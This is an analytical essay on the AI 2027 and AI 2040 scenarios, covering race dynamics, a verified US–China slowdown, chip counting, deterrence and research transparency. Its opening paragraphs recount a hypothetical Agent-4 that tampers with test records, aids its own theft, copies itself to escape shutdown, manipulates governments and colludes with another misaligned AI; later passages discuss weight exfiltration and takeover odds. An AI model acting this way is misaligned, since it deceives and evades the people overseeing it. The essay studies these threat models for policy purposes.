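Agent-4 expects its makers to discover that it is misaligned, so it helps Chinese hackers steal it and hides the evidence of the theft. In China, it allies with DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned. The safety memo reaches the New York Times only after this. The president orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other, but the results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has tampered with its records. He still has Agent-4 shut down because it is probably misaligned.

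In the original slowdown, shutting down Agent-4 makes a safer design possible. In the variant, the shutdown comes too late because Agent-4 has already copied itself to computers around the world. In November it publishes its own weights. It tells dozens of governments that America shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and offers to help them. More than a dozen countries accept, including India, Brazil and Russia. In December Iran attacks an Elaris data centre with drones, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI development continues.

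The two misaligned AIs put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and expect it to fall as Elara-3 improves. They offer to leave Earth alone in return for three quarters of the resources in space. Elara-3 tells the White House, which agrees. To enforce a public treaty, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute for several months, until new chips that can run only a jointly designed AI are ready. People survive and prosper under an American-led world government, much as in the original slowdown, but with far less of the universe.

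Veld first tried an ending without a joint AI, then one in which the joint AI enforced a treaty that served many nations, and both ran into problems. He doesn't know whether those problems reflect reality or the limits of his imagination.

The extra companies help in this story because they increase the chance that someone builds an aligned AI. If each of *n* companies succeeds independently with probability *a*, the chance that at least one succeeds is

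1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ

If each company has a hypothetical, independent 30% chance of aligning its AI, the chance that at least one succeeds is 30% with one company and 66% with three. But the chance that at least one of the three fails is 1 − 0.3³, or 97%. In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, a single unsafe AI is enough for a bad outcome, so extra developers only add danger. In Veld's story, an aligned AI with more compute can hold off two misaligned ones. Whether it could do so in reality is probably the most important open question about a race with many companies, and Veld calls the effect uncertain. An aligned AI benefits from making true claims and may win people's support, while a misaligned one can break laws and needs only one kind of attack, perhaps a biological one, which is harder to defend against.

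A company whose rivals are only a month behind would also hesitate to pause for even a few weeks. But a government that can command all the companies can stop an AI more easily than in the original story, because it can switch off one company's AI and use another's. This is largely why the president in the variant can shut down Agent-4 on evidence that falls short of proof.

The variant can't show that competition between companies is safer overall, because Veld also assumed that alignment is slightly easier and that the government responds more competently. Either assumption could explain why people keep control. Kokotajlo found the sequence a little too fast and too optimistic, though he says similar upheavals followed by a grand treaty happen quite often in the group's games. He also concedes a flaw in his own slowdown ending, in which Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies".

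One reader of the variant objected that four deaths in a hospital would make the news for a day, and that it might take 10,000 deaths to change policy. This objection matters because the variant relies on public anger over the deaths to prepare Congress and the White House to act on the memo. Veld regards early sales of powerful AI as a safeguard because they let people outside the companies see what it can do.

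### Would a short lead win anything?

In *AI 2027*, opponents of a pause fear that China would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Those who expect such an advantage argue that an AI with a large research lead might find an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The adversary's nuclear weapons would then no longer deter the AI's owner.

According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat such methods and would be hard for even a superintelligence to overcome. A country trying to protect its submarines can add decoys or change where they patrol, and only a few of the submarines need to survive. Other sceptics expect spies to pass any breakthrough to the other side before it can be used.

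Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied to *AI 2027* that defence would also improve. He argued that a country two months behind would have AI almost as good as the leader's and could use it to repair its software, detect new diseases and design vaccines. His argument is strongest where a defender can act as quickly as an attacker, as with software that updates itself overnight. It is weaker for biological weapons, because people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine while the disease is spreading.

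Better defence would also do little to protect people in the race ending, because the AIs of both countries have secretly joined forces and the AI that should protect people from an attack is helping to plan it. Buterin's argument is a stronger response to the fear that one country will overpower another than to the fear that neither will control its AI.

A country that leads in AI research still has to turn that lead into power. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, offers a framework for how the United States or China might gain or lose power and influence through advanced AI, and it treats this conversion as something that can fail. A new weapon has to be designed, procured and produced, and troops trained on it, before an army can use it. *AI 2027* partly accounts for this, since both countries spend much of 2028 building robot factories.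 If these steps take a year, a rival that is two months behind in research has most of a year to see what is coming and respond.

The leading country might shorten the delay by choosing forms of power that need little manufacturing, especially cyberattacks. But disabling a rival's networks might not make it surrender while it still had nuclear weapons. Nobody has tried this, and the result would depend on how well the rival had separated its missiles from its networks.

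Rendall and colleagues argue that racing is dangerous whichever side of this dispute is right. They describe three dangers: a rival could win the race, the race could start a war, and people could lose control of the AI. Only the first depends on a decisive advantage being real.

Belief in a two-power race could lead to war even if the race isn't real. AI is much harder to count than missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise, so both governments could expect to win a conflict. One might not know that the other had broken into its networks. A country that felt it was falling behind might also let machines make more decisions about nuclear weapons, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating a launch. A crisis over Taiwan would be harder to contain if both sides thought the island's chips would decide the race.

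A country might not start a war to stop a rival's AI, because its leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction, a cyberattack might not stop the programme, and the rival has nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues accept these reasons, but point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if it could see that the other side's AI was rapidly improving itself.

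Developers could build an AI they cannot control even if no country could gain a decisive advantage from AI or believed it could. Racing makes this more likely by giving each side a reason to cut back on safety. Fearon is sceptical here too, and asks how anyone can usefully define an intelligence that people can't currently conceive of. The reply is that a danger can be hard to imagine and still be probable, as viruses were before modern medicine. This removes a reason for dismissing the danger but doesn't show how large it is. As a rough indication of how seriously researchers take it, 40% of AI researchers in a 2023 survey thought there was at least an even chance that AI that seeks power would emerge by 2043.

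The paper concludes from this that the United States should work on safety both alone and with other countries, and avoid provoking a race. The advice to act alone depends heavily on the judgement that China isn't racing yet. If that judgement is wrong, the United States could lose its lead by slowing down. The authors would presumably answer that a lead in building something nobody can control is worth little, but that answer is only as strong as their case that control is likely to fail.

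### Which assumptions the October choice needs

Sullivan and Feldman derive eight worlds from three yes-or-no questions. The last column of the table applies the committee's dilemma in *AI 2027* to each world, to show how far it extends beyond that scenario.

| Does AI reach superintelligence? | Are breakthroughs easy to copy? | Is China racing? | Does a choice like the October vote arise? |
|---|---|---|---|
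| Yes | No | Yes | Yes, and a pause is expensive because a lost lead is hard to regain |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but racing gains less because a lead does not last |
| Yes | No | No | Yes, if American companies compete, but Washington could slow them all down |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes, as above, though China may follow by copying |
| No (four worlds) | Either | Either | No, since a pause would not risk losing control of the future to a rival |

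*AI 2027* is set in the first two worlds, but a similar choice could arise in all four worlds with superintelligence. A race with China makes the choice harder, but the choice can arise without one, because an American competitor one month behind can put the same pressure on a company. Officials who believe that China is racing will also behave much as the committee does, whether or not they are right.

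The choice arises only if AI greatly speeds up its own development. Otherwise, a company that spent three months checking a suspicious AI would lose only about three months. A twofold speedup is well established at one company, though with a wide margin of error, while a fiftyfold speedup is still a forecast.

A decisive advantage need not be real to drive the race either. In the race ending, the opponents of a pause prevail because they think losing the lead would be a catastrophe, and neither ending has one country defeat the other in a war. If most officials agreed with Fearon and Buterin, the committee would have much less reason to keep using Agent-4, even with the same technology.

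A single vote can settle the matter, however, only if the voters control every project that could build the dangerous AI. OpenBrain's large lead gives the committee nearly that much control within the United States. If several companies were a few weeks apart, a vote about one of them would only change which went first, unless the government could bind them all.

The AI also has to remain under human control until the vote. *AI 2027* depends on Agent-4 being capable enough to be worth the risk and dangerous enough to frighten its makers, yet doing nothing effective to prevent its own shutdown. In Veld's variant, Agent-4 prepares its escape before the memo leaks, and the president's later order to shut it down reaches only some of its copies.

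## How do the US and China agree to slow down in AI 2040?

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, an American president makes the decisive choice, instead of a committee overseeing one company. The president can bind every American company and offer China a treaty that binds Chinese companies too. When Lifland and his colleagues wrote *AI 2027*, they found a long slowdown too hard to believe. In the new story they assume that the American government chooses well, and ask what China would do and how each side could catch the other cheating.

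### From an election to a treaty

*What Is AI 2040* (Hamamoto, 2026) retells the plot year by year. In 2027 Congress passes an AI Transparency Act that changes little. By 2028 the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget, and AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election. In 2029 the president declares that "this mad race toward superintelligence must end" and proposes a joint regime to China.

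China accepts because its leaders have been worrying about job losses, unrest and rogue AI, and they fear what the United States might do if it reached superintelligence first. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, adds in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.

Both countries then pause all new training runs, though customers can keep using existing models. They declare their chips, admit each other's inspectors, and by the end of the year have brought most of the world into an organisation called the Consortium. Research restarts in 2030 under common rules. Companies improve their AIs until 2035, when the best ones match top human experts in every field, and then stop. For the next five years, people use these AIs to work out how to align more powerful ones. In 2040 regulators loosen the limits, and development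 towards superintelligence resumes.

Only AI development is slow in this scenario. The economy grows by about 50% in 2032, and by 2035 AIs and robots do about 85% of all work by economic value. Governments sell permits for compute and robots and share the proceeds, about $1 million for each American adult in 2035. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubts that any realistic scenario has such growth. The inspections could work without such growth.

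AI 2040 recommends the pause, the inspections, the publication of research and the gradual restart, and it predicts the growth and the success in alignment. China's acceptance is also meant to be believable, since Alexander says America makes only good choices in the scenario while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when that benefits them. The starting date is a rough guess. When Larsen began the project, he gave about even odds that AI research would be fully automated by 2030, and Kokotajlo expects it sooner.

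*AI 2040* gives voters a whole election campaign to debate the danger, instead of the few weeks they get in *AI 2027*, but its authors choose the winner. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that frightened voters would reward the candidate with the simplest promise, and that seizing the AI companies is simpler than a treaty with China. He also doubted that politicians would connect AI with China. So *AI 2040* shows how public concern could lead to a deal, but gives little reason to expect that outcome instead of the government seizing the companies.

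### Counting the chips

Each government first has to find out how many AI chips the other has. In a July 2026 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo estimates that large data centres hold about 99% of the compute that matters for AI progress. A few factories make the chips, and one Dutch company makes the lithography machines they need for the most advanced ones.

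The story measures compute in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 of these, worth about $100 million, declare them first. Within a year, the count covers every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Chip factories and other suppliers declare their sales too, so a buyer who hides a purchase leaves a mismatch in the records.

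About 1% of chip sales cannot be traced, mostly because smugglers kept no customer records or owners scrapped the chips. Analysts find half of these chips by looking for data centres in satellite images. For the rest, both governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who comes forward. If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001% of the total, the world has about 280 million, and the 0.5% still missing is 1.4 million. Alexander puts the missing share at 1.5% of existing chips, which would be 4.2 million.

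Inspectors then have to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing security cameras. Chips that report their own location would reduce the need for visits, but they require special hardware.

During the pause, each country fits the other's data centres with devices that confirm the chips are running existing models and not training new ones, which a chip count can't show. Alexander thinks this monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop, so someone needs to start well before 2029 if a president wants it by then. 80,000 Hours estimates that the first round of hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that later equipment would cost 0.1–1% of the price of each new data centre.

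Smuggling could ruin the deal even if both governments were sincere. Kokotajlo points out that American export controls have encouraged smuggling, so China may not know where all its chips are. In that case, it could not prove to the Americans that it had no secret project. He would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them.

From 2030 all chips go to licensed data centres, which inspectors from the other side can audit. Data centres that serve customers keep customer data private, but those that train AIs publish what they do. Both countries raise a common ceiling on AI capabilities, and companies have to present safety cases. Until the mid-2030s, these cases mostly argue that even a misaligned AI could do no serious damage, because its data centre's outside connections are so slow that copying out its weights would take decades, and because AIs from other companies and countries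 watch everything it does.

### Keeping algorithms slow

Counting chips becomes pointless if better algorithms let a small cluster do the work of a huge one. Alexander concedes that no such treaty can work once university-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, because anyone could hide a few machines.

How soon that happens depends on the pace of algorithmic progress. Suppose it takes 100 million H100-equivalents to train a dangerous AI in 2029, and better algorithms divide the requirement by *g* each year. After *n* years, it takes

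100,000,000 / *g*ⁿ

If *g* is 3, the requirement after ten years is about 1,700, which is below the 2,800 that a company had to declare in 2029. If *g* is 1.5, it is still about 1.7 million. These rates are only illustrations, but they show that the treaty must slow down research as well as count chips to last until 2040.

The Consortium therefore tries to get most of its progress from larger training runs, which governments can see and switch off. Companies also profit less from their discoveries because they have to publish them. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project's discussion thread, Romeo Dean, who led the work on verification, conceded on a podcast that this weaker incentive won't be enough and that regulation has to do "the load-bearing part" of the slowdown.

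One episode shows how hard the regulators' job would be. Researchers come close to an AI that keeps learning after its release, from relatively little data. It would be worth a great deal of money, but regulators approve models by testing them before release, and those tests would be of little use if the AI could pick up new abilities afterwards. The AI Futures Project says it would also be "a huge gift" to any covert project. Companies, researchers and governments argue about it in public, so none of them has to discover the problem alone.

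A commenter on the discussion thread imagines a less dramatic case, in which an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a dataset that makes its AI smoother to use. Academics suspect that the AI has also become smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff and is busy with complaints about biased models and an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time it contacts its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have copied the method. The commenter doubts that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two.

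If *g* would otherwise have been 3, halving the pace lowers it to about 1.7. The requirement after ten years is then roughly 410,000 H100-equivalents, which a government could plausibly hide.

Another reader wanted to punish researchers for sharing their discoveries. One of the authors replied that this would have some benefits but would also make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety cases. According to a further reply, if only the American and Chinese governments had an extremely efficient algorithm, each could still run it secretly, so the restriction might keep it from terrorists but fail to preserve the treaty.

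### A secret project under a dam

In a side story about cheating, the Chinese Communist Party builds a covert project beneath a hydroelectric power station. The authors worked out how much electricity it would need and how smuggled chips would get there. The covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the open projects had about 100 million for AI research when the deal began. Alexander reports that, by the team's calculation, a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

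That estimate is sensitive to how strongly research speed depends on compute. If speed rises with the square root of compute, a covert project with 200 times less compute would need about 14 years to do what the open projects do in one. If speed rises only with the fourth root, it would need less than four years, and the treaty would fail long before 2040.

Kokotajlo replies that people who fear the faster case should fear having no deal even more. If a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the giant data centres of an open race could do it in a few months. This is a good reason to want a treaty, but it doesn't make the treaty easier to enforce. Someone who believes hidden clusters are that powerful should expect Plan A to fail and an open race to be worse still.

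### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A lets the world keep building data centres, so the agreement breaking down later would be more dangerous than it breaking down early. In the scenario, the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, more than 200 times as many as in 2029. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a project one year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033.

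AI 2040 proposes that each country be able to destroy the data centres that the other builds after the deal. The new chips could be designed to stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival country. If the governments don't trust the electronics, each country can build its new data centres next to the other, with the United States building in Mongolia and China in Canada. If the deal collapses, American and Canadian forces move to seize the Chinese data centres, and the staff destroy the chips to prevent their capture. Chinese forces move on the American data centres in Mongolia, with the same result. Both countries are left with roughly the compute they had before the deal, and neither has fired missiles at the other's home territory.

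The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, suggested that many Canadians would protest. Kokotajlo answered that some other country would accept in return for money, a share in the data centres or more say over AI.

By 2034 in the scenario, more than 99% of compute has been built since the deal, and the economy depends on it. A government that destroys its rival's new data centres must expect to lose its own, so it has a strong reason not to end the treaty. Kokotajlo argues that this reason grows stronger every year. But the same expected loss makes the threat hard to believe when a breach is small. No president would wreck the American economy because a Chinese company had slightly exceeded the capability ceiling, and a government that knows this can cheat in small steps. Destroying the chips also would not remove the algorithms that everyone had published since 2029, so a new race would start from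 a more advanced point than the old one.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a related form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. According to the center's summary, any state that aggressively pursues AI dominance faces "the threat of preventive sabotage". They think the stand-off could be stable if states communicate how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities and give rivals some view of what happens inside them.

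Their proposal's main advantage over Plan A is that it needs no treaty, since a state can threaten sabotage on its own during a race. However, the state has to recognise a dangerous project before that project succeeds. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) identifies this as the weak point of the analogy with nuclear deterrence. A state that reacts to weak signs may attack a harmless data centre and start a war, while one that waits for proof may act too late. Under Plan A, inspectors would usually see a dangerous training run early, and the means of destroying the new chips would already be in place. Plan A has these advantages only if both governments have signed the treaty, whereas sabotage is meant for a world in which they haven't.

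### The plans the president could have chosen

AI 2040 also sketches what happens if the president chooses differently in 2029. Plans B and C both include talks with China, and both fail because the United States refuses to let China check American compliance. Plan A therefore depends less on China's goodwill than on a president who will admit Chinese inspectors to American data centres.

Hamamoto reports the estimates that accompany the plans. The two outcome columns show Lifland's medians, assuming someone attempts the plan from early 2029. The last column shows the range among five of the six authors.

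| Plan | What the United States does | How the story ends | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | Makes a deal with China that both can check | Superintelligence in 2040, under broadly shared control | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: fight China | Merges the American projects and sabotages China's | By 2031 the president must hand over to the AIs or escalate towards war | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
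| C+: domestic regulation | Slows its own companies by at least two months, without sabotage | No separate story | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: burn the lead | Leaves the leading company to pause briefly for safety | Rivals catch up, the race resumes, and the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* follows | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | Regulates lightly and tries to beat China | Superintelligence in early 2031, then the race ending of *AI 2027* | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
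| S: shut it all down | Seeks a worldwide ban on more capable AI | Left open | No estimate | No estimate | Counted under "other" |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, only in the conclusion that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. In his interview, Kokotajlo puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, somewhat higher, at 5–20%. All five authors who made estimates consider Plan D the most likely.

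Plan A allows far more safety work than Plan D. Under Plan D, about a year passes between the automation of coding and an AI that could take over, and people do 200 researcher-years of safety work in that time. Under Plan A, the same period lasts about six years and allows a million researcher-years.

The authors disagree about how necessary this extra work is. In the Plan C story, Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at roughly 70%, while Ryan Greenblatt puts it at about 20%. For Plan A, the authors' estimates of the same risk range from 19% to 30%. If Greenblatt is right, an international treaty may do little more to prevent an AI takeover than a brief pause by one company would. The case for the treaty would then rest on the other dangers it addresses, which are war and the concentration of power in a few hands.

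Even an unlikely plan can be worth promoting. By Lifland's estimates, moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would raise the overall chance of avoiding a takeover by

0.10 × (72 − 25) = 4.7 percentage points

That is a large effect for a political campaign, if a campaign could achieve it and if the estimates are roughly right.

### The case for a full halt

In Plan S, the new US president declares that "we do not need to build god", and China agrees to a moratorium. Existing models stay in use. Because nobody is training new ones, about twice as much compute is available to run them. By the end of 2030, the agreement covers 99% of the world's AI compute and every advanced chip factory. Covert projects appear, but AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning, and progress slows at least tenfold.

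Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, consider a halt the most credible way to avoid human extinction. They want governments to build an "off switch" in advance, the ability to monitor frontier AI development and restrict it when necessary. A government that doubts the danger of misalignment could still want this ability, because it would also help against terrorism and international instability. A halt also demands less of regulators. They would mainly have to make sure that nobody trains a more capable AI, whereas Plan A requires them to judge repeatedly whether the next AI is safe, and one bad mistake may be catastrophic.

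*AI 2040* is sympathetic to Plan S and says it might be better than its own Plan A. It prefers Plan A because it expects any agreement to break down eventually, and a halt would have achieved less by then. Alignment research would advance more slowly with no new AIs to study. As a warning, Alexander cites New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons and expired in 2026 after Russia's war in Ukraine had strained it, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely survived two years.

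If a treaty has the same chance *h* of collapsing each year, it survives *n* years with probability

(1 − *h*)ⁿ

If the risk of collapse is 5% a year, a treaty signed in 2029 has a 57% chance of lasting until 2040 and an 8% chance of lasting 50 years. At 2% a year, the chances are 80% and 36%. A long halt therefore needs a far more durable treaty than Plan A does, unless the yearly risk falls as people get used to the ban, which might happen if AI research became taboo.

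A commenter on the AI Futures Project's thread suggested making the halt physically hard to reverse. Governments would destroy many of the existing chips, the chip factories and the machines that equip them, and disperse the engineers. He estimated that if the treaty collapsed, rebuilding the industry and training leading AIs again would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate another.

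One of the authors called this plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but warned that a secret cluster of 100,000 chips, which matters little while the rest of the world has billions, could be decisive in a world without advanced computing. The commenter replied that spies would probably discover the cluster, that its chips would wear out in about five years with no replacements, and that its AI would have no robot economy to take over. This reply is persuasive about a slow military build-up, but weaker if the hidden AI can do great damage with biology or cyberattacks alone, because then it needs neither robots nor more chips.

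### Would either government sign?

Kokotajlo thinks that China's leaders probably don't take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously, and that they believe time is on their side. If neither view changes, they will refuse a deal to slow down. They might change their minds after more alarming incidents, or once they see that America's advantage in compute will keep it ahead during the few years that matter. On balance, he thinks the United States is less likely than China to want a deal, because whoever is ahead tends to think things are going well.

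The United States would also have more to give up, because publishing its research would end its lead in algorithms. Kokotajlo calls this a serious concession to China. In return, the United States would lock in part of its lead in compute. In the story, it gets 35% of the world's compute and robots, China gets 20% and everyone else gets 45%.

A reader pointed out that AI 2040 analyses American politics person by person but treats China as a single actor. A treaty that made ordinary Chinese people rich might still weaken Xi Jinping and his circle, who would decide whether to sign. Another commenter answered that those leaders would lose even more if the United States reached superintelligence first, but that answer works only if the leaders expect this to happen soon.

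Kokotajlo's main argument for taking the plan seriously is that governments can change course very quickly in a crisis. The Trump administration went from opposing AI regulation to restricting the release of an Anthropic model, and the United States allied with the Soviet Union after Hitler invaded it. His group has run about 100 war games, and the United States and China agreed to shut down their data centres in quite a few of them, though not in most. As in Intelligence Rising, they usually agreed too late, often after an AI had escaped control, whereas Plan A has to start before that.

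Since publication, Kokotajlo has partly accepted a criticism from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who argued that domestic concerns might drive AI policy more than rivalry with China does. Kokotajlo now thinks the story should have started with American regulation, followed by an invitation to China. In August 2026 his group published tentative proposals for such regulation, including a requirement that companies use about 70% of their compute to serve outside customers. In September he told a Senate subcommittee that the leading companies use around half of their compute for AI research, and that cutting this to about 10% would slow the race significantly.

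Such a law would not require China's signature or foreign inspectors. Kokotajlo argues that it would slow China as well, because Chinese companies copy so much American work. But if those companies made more of their own discoveries, each month of American restraint would shrink the US lead by more, and Congress would face much the same choice as the committee in *AI 2027*.

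## What is total research transparency, and what would it change?

The AI Futures Project recommends total research transparency, which would make nearly everything except the model weights public. This is much more than Kokotajlo was asking for in 2024. The project's main reason is that governments and companies would make better decisions if outsiders could check their reasoning. The second is that openness would make power harder to abuse. Verifying a treaty between the United States and China would not require this openness, because inspectors could do it without telling the public anything.

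### Four disclosures from 2024

*AI 2027* refers readers to an op-ed for a sample of its authors' policy views. This is almost certainly TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), which Kokotajlo wrote with Dean Ball, then a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, an American research centre. California's governor had just vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill on which the two disagreed. But they agreed that nobody knew how far AI would advance in the next decade, and that the public could not deliberate about a technology that companies were building in secret.

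Ball and Kokotajlo proposed four measures, which governments could require or companies could adopt voluntarily:

- A company tells the public when its AI first reaches a major new capability, as the company's own safety plan defines it. It doesn't have to explain how, and it could report through a government institute that keeps its name secret.
- A company publishes the goals and principles that it trains its AI to follow.
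- A company publishes its safety cases, even for AIs that it uses only internally, and may remove sensitive passages. No regulator has to approve them.
- The law protects employees who report violations or extreme risks.

In the *AI 2027* scenario, these measures would have warned the public much earlier. Under the first measure, OpenBrain would have had to announce in January 2027 that Agent-2 might be able to escape, if its safety plan counted this ability as major. China would have learned nothing from the announcement about how to build Agent-2.

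The measures would have helped less with Agent-4. OpenBrain could have published a sincere but mistaken safety case, and outsiders could not have tested it without access to the model or its training. The 2026 plan addresses this problem by also opening the evidence to outsiders.

But the larger 2026 plan lacks one attraction of the smaller one, because it would publish companies' proprietary methods. Ball and Kokotajlo deliberately avoided requiring that in TIME, where they recommended transparency partly because it had fewer downsides than other regulation and was more likely to win wide support.

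### Inside a transparent data centre

The plan sorts data centres into two types. Inference data centres run finished AIs for customers. Anyone can send them a request, but only verified answers from approved models can leave. Research data centres run experiments and train new AIs. Technology companies still own them, and several companies share each campus, where American and Chinese auditors make sure every company logs its work.

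In an August 2026 podcast from Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, Kokotajlo said that slow connections between the chips could make an inference data centre extremely inefficient for training. Customer data stays private, with exceptions for dangerous work. Companies must keep logs when customers use AI to build robots or chips, or for research relevant to engineered pandemics. Guards physically carry these logs to the research data centres, where safety researchers can study them.

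Each research data centre sorts its information into three databases. The opaque database holds the model weights, the numbers that a model computes as it works, some of the training data and some of the training settings. No human, including company employees, can look at it directly. The internal database holds everything else, including code, instructions to the AIs and the AIs' written reasoning. Only people on site can read it directly. The public database records everything that enters or leaves the data centre, including the work that company researchers do from outside.

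Someone who wants to know how a field of research is progressing can ask an AI on site to search the internal database and write a short report, which then goes into the public database. Members of the public can also buy compute in the research data centre and run their own experiments on half-trained models, with the same access as the company's researchers.

To protect the weights, the plan limits outgoing data to about 1 megabyte per second. For a model of 10 terabytes, a thief would need

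10,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 10,000,000 seconds, or about 116 days

That assumes the thief can use the whole connection. Since everything that leaves also goes into the public database, the thief would have to disguise the weights as ordinary reports. If the disguised weights made up 1% of the traffic, the theft would take almost 32 years, or about eight if the thief could first compress the model to a quarter of its size.

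The limit doesn't protect algorithms, because a description of a new training method might take up only 100 kilobytes, which can be sent out in a tenth of a second. The limit also doesn't cover the fast connection that carries finished models to the inference data centres, so the weights are only as safe as that connection and the computers at the other end.

A megabyte is roughly the text of a long novel, so a great many reports can leave each day, but they are only a small part of what millions of AIs write. The plan auctions the outgoing capacity, so the public would see only what someone had paid to release, although everyone could then read it for free. A university that wants to examine a safety case may therefore have to wait for someone else to pay for its release.

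### Bad rules or secret projects

The AI Futures Project compared total research transparency with three alternatives. The percentages in the table are its very rough guesses, and it has invited security experts to improve on them.

| | Total research transparency | Filtered transparency | Algorithmic security | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the public can see | Nearly all research | Auditors' reports, after both governments have approved them and perhaps removed passages | Almost nothing | There is no large-scale research to see |
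| Where researchers work | Anywhere, through logged connections | On site, but they can go home | On site, and they can't leave or send messages out | Nobody trains new AIs |
| Share of new algorithms that leaks | About 67% | About 47% | About 14% | None, since there are no new ones |
| Public debate about safety cases | Well informed | Depends on what the governments remove | Uninformed | There are no new safety cases |

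Even under total transparency, only about two thirds of algorithmic progress leaks, because part of that progress consists of large datasets that stay internal. Under filtered transparency, almost half still leaks, because researchers remember ideas when they leave work. A RAND report similarly finds that algorithmic insights are far harder to contain than model weights, because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise.

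If these guesses are right, filtered transparency is a poor choice for anyone who worries mainly about leaks, because it gives up most public scrutiny and still lets a hidden project learn roughly 70% of what it would learn under total transparency. Algorithmic security protects much more, but outsiders can't check the auditors' judgement.

How much the leaks matter depends on how quickly algorithms improve. Take the earlier example, in which a dangerous AI needs 100 million H100-equivalents in 2029 and better algorithms divide that by *g* each year. Suppose now that a hidden project learns only a fraction *f* of the progress, measured on a multiplicative scale, and discovers nothing itself. After ten years it needs

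100,000,000 / *g*^(10*f*)

| H100-equivalents needed after ten years | *g* = 1.5 | *g* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 6.6 million | 64,000 |
| Filtered transparency | 15 million | 570,000 |
| Algorithmic security | 57 million | 21 million |

The covert project in *AI 2040* has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. If algorithmic progress is slow, that is far too little under any of the three options, so openness does little harm. If progress is fast, it is nearly eight times what the project needs under total transparency, slightly too little under filtered transparency, and far too little under algorithmic security.

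Openness is therefore much safer if regulators can hold back new algorithms. The AI Futures Project agrees. Its main protection against leaks is to prevent dangerous discoveries, and it expects openness to help regulators do this. If regulators fail, the public database will help anyone who is hiding chips.

The AI Futures Project recommends total transparency because it fears poor regulation more than covert projects. Replying to a reader, one author estimated a chance of around 10% that a covert project would match top human experts undetected before 2040, and a chance of about 50% that the deal would collapse or seriously weaken by then. Collapse is a third risk, and it counts against the recommendation because every government would then be free to use the published algorithms in a new race.

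### What company secrecy does to an audit

The best evidence on how secrecy hampers scrutiny comes from people who evaluate AI companies. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, works at METR, the outside research group that studied Anthropic in October 2026. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she describes METR's work on its Frontier Risk Report, which informed the public about the risk of losing control of AI at the leading companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part.

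METR had to plan its argument before it saw the evidence, and every question needed an obvious connection to misalignment. For example, it could ask whether a company's models reasoned in something other than English, as Agent-3 does in *AI 2027*, and all four companies said theirs did not. But a request for a detailed description of the training process wasn't allowed, even though the answer might have revealed a danger nobody at METR had thought of. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security by asking "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" without having the blueprints.

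Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and the companies could redact anything they had shared. For months, only a tiny group at METR could see and discuss all the evidence. Once the redactions were complete and the group could talk to more of its peers, many new considerations came up. During METR's first test of a company's defences from the inside, a single employee knew the details and had to hide the test's progress from a manager for three weeks.

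Redaction therefore affected the analysis as well as the published text. Cotra doesn't name a conclusion that the later discussions overturned, so it's hard to tell how much the delay mattered. She also works for an organisation that needs better access to do its job. But her account is specific, and it describes companies that had agreed to cooperate.

Auditors can see more when they review a single document. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. The reviewers read five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. They can therefore warn readers if the missing passages would change readers' conclusions, but readers have to trust METR's judgment.

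### What a wider circle of experts could do

Some of the claimed benefits of total transparency need many more people to have access, but not necessarily the whole public.

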